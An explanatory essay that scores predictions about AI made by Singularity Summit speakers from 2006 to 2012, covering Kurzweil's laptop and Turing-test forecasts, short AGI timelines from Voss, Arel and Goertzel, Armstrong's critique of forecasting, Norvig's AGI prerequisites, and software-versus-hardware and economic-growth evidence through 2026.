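# What Singularity Summit speakers predicted about AI, 2006–2012, and how the predictions turned out

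## The seven summits, their records and how a claim is scored

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference on advanced artificial intelligence and related technologies. It took place seven times, first at Stanford University in 2006 and last in San Francisco in 2012. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran it for most of those years. Speakers forecast when machines would match human intelligence, how engineers would achieve this and what harm might follow. Many of their deadlines have now passed.

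### Hosts, money and audience

The first summit was a free one-day event on 13 May 2006. The Singularity Institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) circulated the press release in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. It lists the host as Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, an interdisciplinary programme on minds and machines. The institute was one of six co-sponsors, along with Clarium Capital (the hedge fund of PayPal's co-founder Peter Thiel), the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, a design studio, a biotechnology company and a student transhumanist club. When a blogger called the institute the main force behind the event, its director, Tyler Emerson, objected that it was a Stanford event. His correction is at the foot of Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. The institute's later account, on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* index page, credits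 MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the summit and omits the Stanford programme.

The institute organised the summit from 2007. That year's event ran for two days at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that tickets were $50 to draw a large crowd, when such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. The science journalist Ronald Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance at about 600. Two years later, in New York, a weekend ticket cost $498 and more than 800 people attended, according to Forbes (2009), which also reported that Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000. MIRI describes the later summits as a joint production with Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation.

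The speakers included working AI researchers such as Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, and Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the founders of DeepMind. Thiel and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson were among the investors who spoke. Organisers also invited sceptics, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil in 2008. Norvig had doubts too. In 2007, Bailey reported, he pointed out that neither world economic growth nor life expectancy had accelerated over the past century, and Kurzweil answered that his curves were mainly about information technology. Much of the programme had little to do with AI, with talks on personal genomics, mice that regrow tissue and the history of violence. Because an institute with a cause picked most of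 the speakers, their forecasts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

### What speakers meant by the Singularity

Even in the 2006 press release, "Singularity" has two senses. One is the creation of superintelligence, meaning a mind well beyond the human level. The other, Kurzweil's, is a future period of technological change so fast that it permanently transforms human life. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more modest idea, an AI that can do about the full range of mental work that people can. Speakers often called it "human-level AI."

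The idea that links AGI to superintelligence is the "intelligence explosion", a phrase from the statistician I. J. Good. Slashdot's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007) quotes his 1965 argument that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that runs on better software alone from loops that also need better chip designs or new chip factories, which take longer to build.

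The 2007 summit opened the subject to a wider public. Shortly afterward, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mixing different ideas into "Singularity paste", and he sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up later advances, so anyone extrapolating from the recent past will underestimate how much change is coming. The strong version is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date AI's arrival fairly precisely.

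*Event horizon* is the school of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who proposed the term "singularity". Vinge's core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and produce a different kind of future. In its strong form, the claim is that this future is completely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being as intelligent as it is, just as predicting a chess computer's moves requires playing at its level.

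*Intelligence explosion* is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is the feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers k others on average and k is below 1, the chain stops after about 1/(1 − k) improvements, or about ten when k = 0.9. If k is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it reaches a physical limit.

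Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Extending today's chip trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who denies that such forecasts are possible, and Good, who argued that such AI would speed up the trend. The schools also differ in how many checkable predictions they make. Believers in smooth curves give dates, while believers in an explosion mostly predict what would follow once machines pass some threshold. Vinge made the fewest checkable predictions, and advised the 2012 audience to consider many scenarios, including extreme ones.

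### What survives

MIRI's index lists the talks of each year and links to audio, transcripts or both. The counts below include panels and opening remarks.

| Year | Place | Items in the index | Items with a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | 15 | 1 |
| 2007 | San Francisco | 25 | 20 |
| 2008 | San Francisco Bay Area | 15 | 0 |
| 2009 | New York | 31 | 5 |
| 2010 | San Francisco Bay Area | 21 | 3 |
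| 2011 | New York | 24 | 6 |
| 2012 | San Francisco | 17 | 16 |

The 2007 and 2012 summits account for 28% of the items but 71% of the transcripts, so a text search for forecasts will mostly find what people said in those two years. The 2007 programme included many founders of AI companies, who had reason to sound hopeful, while the index has only audio for the theorists Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2009 and for Legg in 2010. A tally from transcripts therefore probably makes speakers look more willing to predict near dates than they were, though nobody can be sure without listening to the untranscribed talks.

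Volunteers did much of the transcription, and Omohundro (2007) thanks one of them by name in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. In the comments under *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, volunteers report finishing transcripts of four talks from 2008 and six from 2009 that the index lists with audio alone. The index also omits a 2009 talk on DNA by Ned Seeman, which a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) mentioned on the day. It attaches the names of three panellists to Kurzweil's 2007 dialogue, but the panel and the dialogue are separate sessions in the copy of the institute's earlier list that Galili (2007) posted.

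Press reports fill some gaps but add their own bias. Bailey's long and otherwise careful article gives only two forecasts of when AI would arrive, Kurzweil's and an even bolder one from the entrepreneur Peter Voss, although the programme announced 17 speakers. Mic's *Human Immortality*, on the 2012 summit, opens with the most startling lines from the talks. Critics could be just as selective. The New Atlantis blogger admitted to being distracted during a talk on a technical roadmap, then called it a hodgepodge. Cautious remarks are less interesting to report, so they are the most likely to be missing from the record in years without transcripts.

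### From a remark to a verdict

Scoring a claim starts with its source. Recordings and transcripts rank highest, followed by reports written at the time. Later recollections rank last because people tend to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. Even good transcripts can contain errors. The official transcript of *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (Vinge, 2012) has "Folded" where Vinge must have meant Foldit, the protein-folding game, and a transcriber can mishear numbers too.

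Next, the scorer writes down what would count as fulfilling the prediction, ideally without looking at the outcome, and works out the deadline from the date of the talk. A prediction made in September 2007 for "within ten years" has a deadline of September 2017. The scorer also records any odds or conditions the speaker gave, such as a large rise in funding.

The claim then gets one of six verdicts. It is *right* if everything it called for happened by the deadline, *partly right* if it had separable parts and only some of them came true, and *wrong* if the deadline passed without the event. A claim is still wrong if the event happened late, although the length of the delay is worth noting. A claim is *not yet due* if its deadline is still ahead. A forecast of the form "if X, then Y" is marked *condition not met* if X never happened. A claim is *not testable* if it has no workable deadline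 or if no observation could settle it.

Verdicts treat a hesitant forecast and a confident one alike. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does not. For a single forecast it is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it fails to; one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Averaging over many forecasts gives a speaker's overall score.

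A Brier score requires a numerical probability, but summit speakers mostly used words. James Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, called greater-than-human machine minds "very likely in the coming fifty years". One listener may take that for 75% and another for 95%. A scorer can deal with this by assigning each phrase a range in advance, applying the same range to every speaker and computing the score at both ends. US intelligence agencies give their analysts such a scale: 55–80% for "likely", 80–95% for "very likely" and 95–99% for "almost certainly". On that scale, Hughes will score between 0.0025 and 0.04 if such minds exist by 2057, and between 0.64 and 0.90 if they do not. A scorer who chose the range afterwards could make Hughes look better or worse at will. If a speaker gave no odds, even in words, no Brier score can be computed, and reading a bare "will" as 100%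 would penalize the speaker for speaking plainly.

### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar laptop

A forecast about hardware ought to be an easy case, and this one is less easy than it looks. At the 2007 summit, according to Bailey, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate the human brain within 15 years. (Kurzweil's better-known date, 2029, is for human-level AI itself.)

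The source is middle-grade because Bailey wrote it two days after the event but paraphrased the claim. MIRI's index lists a transcript of the dialogue, which would take precedence if its wording differed from Bailey's. The date is firm because KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil to participate in Singularity Summit via videoconference* (2007) puts the session on 9 September. The claim therefore fell due on 9 September 2022. Bailey mentions no odds or conditions.

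The hard step is deciding whether a prediction has been fulfilled. *An interview with Ray Kurzweil* (Cohen, 2010) records that Kurzweil treated hardware and software as separate requirements for human-level AI. The laptop therefore only has to be fast enough, and need not run a working brain simulation, but estimates of the speed required differ. In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, he put the brain's capabilities at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he described 10¹⁶ to Cohen as the "most conservative analysis". The physicist Seth Lloyd gives a higher figure, about 10¹⁷, in Edge's *Communal Intelligence*. Vinge told the 2012 summit that such estimates of the brain, and the chip trends that people compare with them, were both "highly dubious".

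The other side of the comparison is a good $1,000 laptop from 2022. The strongest machines near that price had Nvidia's RTX 3060 laptop graphics chip. It has 3,840 cores, each performing two operations per cycle at up to 1.7 billion cycles per second, or about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per second in total. That figure is for 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven decimal digits. The chip also has special circuits that perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 values.

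| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Laptop counted in 32-bit arithmetic | Laptop counted in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | too slow by a factor of 8 | about fast enough |
| 10¹⁵ | too slow by a factor of 80 | too slow by a factor of 10 |
| 10¹⁶ | too slow by a factor of 800 | too slow by a factor of 100 |

Either column is defensible. Neuroscientists usually simulate neurons with high-precision numbers, but artificial neural networks often run well on 8-bit ones, and real synapses are noisy enough that seven digits of precision may be unnecessary for simulating them. Kurzweil's prediction does worse with a more ordinary laptop. Apple's $999 MacBook Air managed about 2.6 × 10¹² operations in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.1 × 10¹³ on its AI circuits, both below even the lowest estimate. Adjusting for inflation hardly helps, since $1,000 in 2007 was worth about $1,400 in 2022, which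 bought a chip perhaps a quarter faster.

Speed is also the most lenient test. Bailey's article describes CCortex, a project to model the human cortex with 20 trillion connections. At one byte per connection, that model would need 20 terabytes of memory, more than a thousand times the working memory of a typical laptop at this price.

The verdict is *wrong*. A claim that some amount of computing is "sufficient" should be judged against the cautious estimate, which Kurzweil himself puts at 10¹⁶. The laptop falls short of that by a factor of 100 or more. The forecast holds only with the lowest estimate and the coarsest arithmetic. In a later talk, according to Coconote's transcript, Kurzweil said that computing doubles every 1.4 years. At that pace, a $1,000 laptop would reach 10¹⁶ around 2032 in 8-bit arithmetic and around 2036 in 32-bit.

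## When human-level AI would arrive

Kurzweil's laptop forecast was only about hardware. Speakers also predicted when human-level AI would arrive, with dates ranging from 2012 into the next century.

### Ten years or less

Peter Voss, who ran a small company called Adaptive A.I., gave the boldest dates. At the 2007 summit, he said that AIs would "almost certainly" arrive within ten years and "quite likely" within five, according to Bailey, who quoted him directly two days after the summit closed. That is good for a press source, but a transcript of the talk exists and would be a better source. Voss clearly meant AIs with at least human ability, since he asked the audience to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 PhD scientists working day and night on ageing.

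His deadlines were September 2012 and September 2017, and both predictions were wrong under any reasonable definition of AGI. By the second deadline, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go player, but it could only play Go.

On the intelligence agencies' scale, "almost certainly" means 95–99%, so Voss's ten-year claim has a Brier score between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. The scale doesn't include "quite likely", but if it means the same as "likely" (55–80%), his five-year claim scores between 0.30 and 0.64. A forecaster who gave each claim a 10% chance would have scored 0.01 on each. One miss at 95% doesn't by itself show poor calibration, since one in twenty such forecasts should fail. The two misses also aren't fully independent evidence, because much of what kept AGI from arriving by 2012 also kept it from arriving by 2017.

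Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tennessee, spoke in New York in October 2009. MIRI's index has only audio of the talk, but two bloggers who attended wrote about it. The science blogger Razib Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, summarised Arel's main point as AGI being "perhaps on the order of 10 years" away. The New Atlantis blogger reported that Arel asked how many people thought AGI was achievable within ten years, and was surprised when only about a fifth raised their hands. Arel had already described a ten-year roadmap in a video interview that Orban (2009) posted before the event, in *Singularity Summit 09 coming up in New York*. Orban's summary gives the cost as "millions, not billions."

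That puts Arel's deadline at October 2019, and his prediction was *wrong*. OpenAI's GPT-2, the best-known language model at the time, could write a plausible paragraph but could not stay coherent for much longer. Given the budget Arel said was needed, lack of money is a poor explanation, since DeepMind alone was by then spending hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The audience did better than Arel. If the raised hands are treated as a 20% forecast, the crowd's Brier score is 0.04, although a show of hands is a count of people and gives little information about the odds each of them had in mind.

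Ben Goertzel, who headed the AI company Novamente, talked of ten years too, but on a condition. UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007) mentions a talk he gave about a year earlier called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity — If We Really, Really Try." He seems to have given it elsewhere, as MIRI's index lists no talk by Goertzel at the 2006 summit. The same index calls his 2007 summit talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity," with the same rider. In 2009, The New Atlantis blogger heard him say that seven years were left. The arithmetic is consistent:

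2006 + 10 = 2007 + 9 = 2009 + 7 = 2016

Goertzel deserves credit for not letting the date slide by continuing to say "ten years." In its summary of his views, IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) describes a machine that understands what it is and applies what it has learned in one context to another. But no such machine existed by the end of 2016, and a Singularity was even further off.

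The forecast applied only if people really, really tried. Goertzel did not think they were doing so in 2009, when he closed his talk by asking for money and C++ programmers. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that companies invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, but most of that paid for narrow products, and Goertzel's open-source project, OpenCog, never had more than a small team. If the condition means a large, deliberate push for AGI, nobody made one in time, and the verdict is *condition not met*.

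That verdict is rather lenient, because Goertzel's forecast was almost impossible to prove wrong. He did not say how much money or how many researchers would be needed, so even if AGI projects had spent $30 billion and produced nothing, a defender could still have said that the world had not tried hard enough. Stating a figure in 2006, such as $100 million a year from 2008, would have made the forecast testable.

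### Kurzweil's 2029 and the Turing test

Kurzweil spoke at all seven summits, and in the surviving reports he gave the same date each time it came up. A later newsletter, *The Year Was 2006*, quotes him as saying in his Stanford keynote that "computers will pass the Turing Test by 2029." Bailey reports that in 2007 he predicted AIs "before 2030," and Forbes gave his date as 2029 again in 2009. None of these is a transcript, but Kurzweil had already bet on the date in writing, so it is hardly in doubt.

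Kurzweil based his date on trends in brain research. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argues that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, databases of scans grow about as fast, and working models of the brain follow once the data and tools exist. The chatbots that now do well on Turing tests learned from text, and brain scans contributed little to their development. If a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, that would therefore support his date more than his reasoning.

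Turing's 1950 proposal began with a parlour game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be a woman. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the five-minute limit and 70% figure in many accounts of the test come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, and were never his criterion.

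The best-known modern version of the Turing test is by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, who released it in 2025 and published it in a leading journal, PNAS, in May 2026. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that a judge chats by text with two hidden partners at once, a person and a program, and must say which is the person. Random guessing would pick the program half the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of games when it was told to play a human character. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%. The results depend heavily on the instructions. In an earlier study by the same pair, GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced judges it was human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people.

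A Finnish experiment tried a harder setting, a small language and culture that the model might know less well. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 completed games. The researchers had predicted in advance that judges would beat chance. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 wrong and three undecided. The study's measure subtracts wrong verdicts from right ones and divides by the number of games:

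(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

Zero would mean that judges could not tell at all. But only 33 decided, so the true rate of correct answers among them could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to a little over two-thirds. The result therefore does not show that skilled Finnish judges cannot tell.

Critics object to this style of test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) calls the San Diego game a very simple version of the Turing test at which people do badly, and argues that if judges score below 50%, the researchers must have run the experiment wrongly. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker, because judges who noticed no differences would score about 50%. To score well below that, they must have noticed real differences and misread them, for instance by taking slang and mistakes as proof of a person.

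The length of the conversation may matter more. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit and used the man-imitates-woman game as a benchmark, as Turing had proposed. Participants took more than five minutes over both games, and only one mistook the model for a person. But the model was GPT-4, which was already old, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of longer conversations from that of a weaker model. The San Diego researchers later tried conversations of up to 15 minutes, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*.

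Kurzweil's own conditions are much stricter. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. The rules, in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, call for three judges, three human contestants and one computer. Each judge interviews each contestant for two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The computer must then clear two hurdles:

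- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- Each judge ranks the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The judges may not use machine help, so they cannot run a suspicious answer through a detector. A three-member committee settles the details. It has one member from each side and a third whom those two choose.

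Each of these judges would have two hours rather than fifteen minutes, enough time to return to an earlier answer, teach the contestant a new game or wait for signs of boredom. A modern model would also have to avoid showing more knowledge than a person would have. Still, in October 2025 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance of a pass on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett's (2020) question about this wager.

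The verdict on Kurzweil's prediction is *not yet due*. If five-minute chats are a sufficient test, he was right several years early. But he chose the harder test four years before the first summit, and it seems proper to hold him to it.

### Twenty years, fifty years

In the abstract of his 2007 talk, Hughes forecast that greater-than-human machine minds were "very likely" within fifty years, which sets a deadline of September 2057. On stage, he assumed only that AGI was "likely," and admitted that he had no calculations behind the belief, which he had held since he was about twelve. The verdict is *not yet due*. The abstract describes these minds as "sentient" and "self-willed," and there is no agreed test for sentience, so even if machines clearly exceed human ability by 2057, the rest of the claim could remain undecided.

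DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 summit, but their best-known forecasts come from elsewhere. On his blog at the end of 2011, Legg gave human-level AGI a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. It peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028, and Legg said he was leaving the forecast unchanged from earlier years. Measured from the date of the post, a log-normal curve with that peak and mean gives a little under even odds of AGI by the end of 2026, so its absence so far is only weak evidence against the forecast. Hassabis has said in later interviews that the founders thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, which points to about 2030. That is a recollection, the weakest grade of source, but it fits what Legg was writing at the time.

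### Why Armstrong distrusted all of them

At the last summit, in October 2012, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined such forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong 2012) used a Singularity Institute database with 95 dated predictions of AGI going back to the 1950s. He reduced each to a median year, which he admitted was somewhat subjective. The dates varied widely. A third of them fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast, near enough to make the work seem worthwhile but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. The forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. He found no real evidence for a popular joke that people predict AGI for just before their own deaths.

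He also said that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error. The public data did not classify forecasters as experts or non-experts, and Armstrong and his co-author Kaj Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. When AI Impacts classified the forecasters itself, it found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic forecasters in each group and about sixty among the least optimistic. This does not show that either group was better informed, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. They were also more likely to speak at a Singularity Summit.

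Armstrong's explanation for the poor record does not depend on the faulty comparison. He argued that experts do well when they get feedback and can split a problem into parts, and that AGI forecasters mostly had neither advantage. He also distinguished "grind" from "insight." Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, like making the next Hollywood blockbuster, and past cases show roughly how long it takes. The timing of an insight can't be estimated this way, and his example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Many forecasters, he said, are predicting insight but treat it as grind. They argue that computers will match the brain's raw power by some year and that AGI will therefore exist by then, without explaining how that power would produce intelligence.

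The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This partly supports Armstrong's view, since no one could have predicted that year from what was known in 2012. But it also makes his distinction between insight and grind less clear. If large numbers of AI systems can work on open problems, some insights may be a product of computing power and effort, and therefore of grind.

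Armstrong himself gave an 80% chance that AGI would take between 5 and 100 years, arriving between October 2017 and October 2112. If he split the remaining 20% evenly, he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving before October 2017, one month after Voss's second deadline. That 10% forecast scores 0.01. The 5-to-100-year range is *not yet due*.

So wide a range is safe but says little about any particular date. Suppose that the 80% is spread evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, a common choice when even the order of magnitude is uncertain. The five years from October 2027 to October 2032 then get

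0.8 × ln(20/15) / ln(100/5) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. If AGI does arrive in those years, Legg and Kurzweil will have been far more informative than Armstrong. Their forecasts also sit awkwardly with his warning about the 15-to-25-year band. Kurzweil's 2029 was 23 years away at the first summit and 17 at the last, and DeepMind's twenty years lies in the middle of the band. The forecasts that have clearly failed were the shorter ones.

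### How near AGI stands in December 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) sharply shortened the estimates of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, which is limited support for a forecast about virtually all tasks. Armstrong's advice to widen the range applies to them as well.

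Both of their thresholds are higher than AGI. AGI has arguably arrived if it requires only ordinary human competence across a broad range of tasks, but not if it must also work reliably for months without supervision. Under the first definition, Kurzweil's "before 2030" and DeepMind's twenty-year forecast have already come true. The table uses the stricter definition, so it leaves both open. Voss's and Arel's predictions were wrong under either definition.

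| Speaker | Forecast | Best source used | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, 2007 | AI "quite likely" within five years | Quotation in the press | September 2012 | Wrong |
| Voss, 2007 | AI "almost certainly" within ten years | Quotation in the press | September 2017 | Wrong |
| Arel, 2009 | AGI in about ten years | Two blogs written at the time | October 2019 | Wrong |
| Goertzel, 2006–2009 | Positive Singularity by 2016 "if we really, really try" | Talk titles and a live blog | End of 2016 | Condition not met |
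| Kurzweil, 2006–2012 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Press reports; his own wager rules | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2007 | AIs exist before 2030 | Paraphrase in the press | End of 2029 | Not yet due; depends on definition |
| Hughes, 2007 | Greater-than-human machine minds "very likely" within fifty years | His own abstract | September 2057 | Not yet due |
| Armstrong, 2012 | 80% chance that AGI takes 5 to 100 years | Official transcript | October 2112 | Not yet due |
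| Legg, 2011 (outside the summits) | AGI most likely around 2025, mean 2028 | His own blog | No single date | Not yet due; depends on definition |
| Hassabis, 2010 (outside the summits) | AGI in about twenty years | Later recollection | About 2030 | Not yet due; depends on definition |

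## How AI would be built and what it would do

A forecaster can correctly predict how engineers will build AGI even if they get the date wrong. Few summit claims about methods had deadlines, so judging them mostly means comparing what the speakers recommended with the systems that worked.

### Norvig's six prerequisites

In September 2007, Peter Norvig listed six things that an AGI would need, and he returned five years later to assess what he had said. *Google co-evolving with the Web* (Farber, 2007) and *Google and Continuous Improvement*, both written by people in the audience, give nearly identical versions of his list.

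The least familiar item is probabilistic first-order logic. First-order logic expresses rules about objects and their relations, such as "if two people are friends and one smokes, the other smokes too." Real rules have exceptions, so a probabilistic version gives each rule a weight. In Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos published in 2006, the probability of a possible state of the world x is

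P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which that rule holds, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the smoking rule has a weight of 1.1, each extra exception makes a world about three times less likely, because e^1.1 ≈ 3.

| Norvig's item | In plain words | Large models in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic first-order logic | Explicit rules, each with a degree of certainty | No such component; models pick up what reasoning they have from training | Wrong |
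| Hierarchical representation and problem solving | Building faces out of lines and lines out of pixels; splitting a task into smaller ones | Many stacked layers; agents break long tasks into steps | Right |
| Learning over these | The program finds the patterns itself | Training sets billions of internal numbers, or "weights" | Right |
| Lots of data | Millions or billions of examples | Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word pieces | Right |
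| Online | Learning continues during use | Weights normally stay fixed after training; search and stored notes supply newer facts | Wrong so far |
| Efficiently | Modest use of computing and data | Good use of chips, but over 100,000 times more text than a child hears | Partly right |

Norvig's list is partly right as a description of how the best systems work, but he offered it as a list of prerequisites for AGI. Only an AGI that lacked one of the items could refute that claim. If today's models already count as AGI, then AGI needed neither the logic nor the online learning. Under a stricter definition, the question is open, and online learning may be one of the missing pieces. Hassabis still described continual learning as unsolved in 2026.

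Norvig's best predictions were about data. In a Singularity Summit interview reposted on the blog page *2 Day Workshop on Rule Based Expert Systems* (2008), he said that Google's translation software improved linearly as engineers fed it more examples, and that he expected the gains to level off at some point. He added in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2010) that learning language from examples is hopeless with little data but suddenly starts to work somewhere in the millions or billions. He probably meant that the improvement in translation was linear on a graph with a logarithmic axis, since Google's published results from 2007 show a roughly constant gain for each doubling of the data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar pattern in language models, whose prediction error fell in proportion to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of text. Ten times the text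 therefore cut the error by about 20%.

At the 2012 summit Norvig revisited his list and dropped the logic item. He also reported on a Google network trained on 16,000 processor cores, using stills from 10 million YouTube videos. Nobody had labelled the pictures, yet one unit learned to respond to cats' faces. That same month a University of Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on two gaming graphics cards. Norvig had therefore made his correction before most of the field was convinced.

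Another of his 2007 arguments was weaker. He searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the words "unlike previous" and found that authors had been claiming novelty in much the same way since 1968. He inferred that no major discovery was near. He gave no deadline, so the claim is *not testable*. AlexNet came five years and one month later, which would support his claim if "near" meant within five years. But the search could hardly have detected a coming breakthrough, because authors always claim novelty and a real breakthrough looks like any other paper at first. Geoffrey Hinton's influential paper on training deep networks had already appeared in 2006.

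### Software or hardware

In 2012 Norvig also said that software would matter more than hardware for the next five to ten years, a period ending between October 2017 and October 2022.

In the most direct test, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period. That comparison clearly favors Norvig. But an earlier OpenAI analysis found that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Most of that growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

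Later studies give computing at least an equal share. For image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) found that algorithms and computing had contributed about equally. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated that algorithmic progress halves the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Epoch has also estimated that the computing in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five a year. Taking 4.5, the share due to algorithms is

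ln 2.8 / (ln 2.8 + ln 4.5) ≈ 0.41

or about 40%. Ho's team, using a different method, put it between 5% and 40%.

Any such split between software and hardware is somewhat artificial, because better software was worth so much partly because companies had bought so much hardware. Ho's estimate implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to account for that gain, but individual improvements, tested at small scale or taken from the literature, explained less than a factor of 100. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing used.

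The prediction was *partly right*. Software improved faster than chips did, but it contributed less than the total growth in computing. Intel's Justin Rattner told the 2008 summit that Moore's Law would probably last until at least 2020 (Wood 2008, *The Singularity will go mainstream*). Nvidia's largest graphics chip went from 1.4 billion transistors in 2008 to 54 billion in 2020, doubling about every 2.3 years. Rattner was *right* if Moore's Law allows for doubling slightly slower than every two years.

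### Growth figures and a gradual Singularity

Norvig said in 2007 that world economic growth had not accelerated. According to Bailey, Norvig put it at 1.6% a year over the past century. That must be growth per person, since total output grew nearly twice as fast.

The figures for 2026 still show no clear acceleration, so Norvig's point remains right. In January the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.3% for the year, below the 3.7% average for 2000–2019. American growth looks stronger, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter by the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Axios (November 2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision partly to business investment driven by AI. But that rate covers a single quarter, and building data centres adds to output whether or not they later make anyone more productive.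 The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that output per hour rose 2.1% over a year, which matches the average since 1947.

Kurzweil also objected that such figures miss improvements in quality. Bailey illustrated this with an Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory, which cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars. A new iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. Computers are a poor example, because American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since 1985. The objection is stronger for free services such as web search and chatbots. But the undercount could hide an acceleration only if it were growing. In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf examined American data and found no sign that it was.

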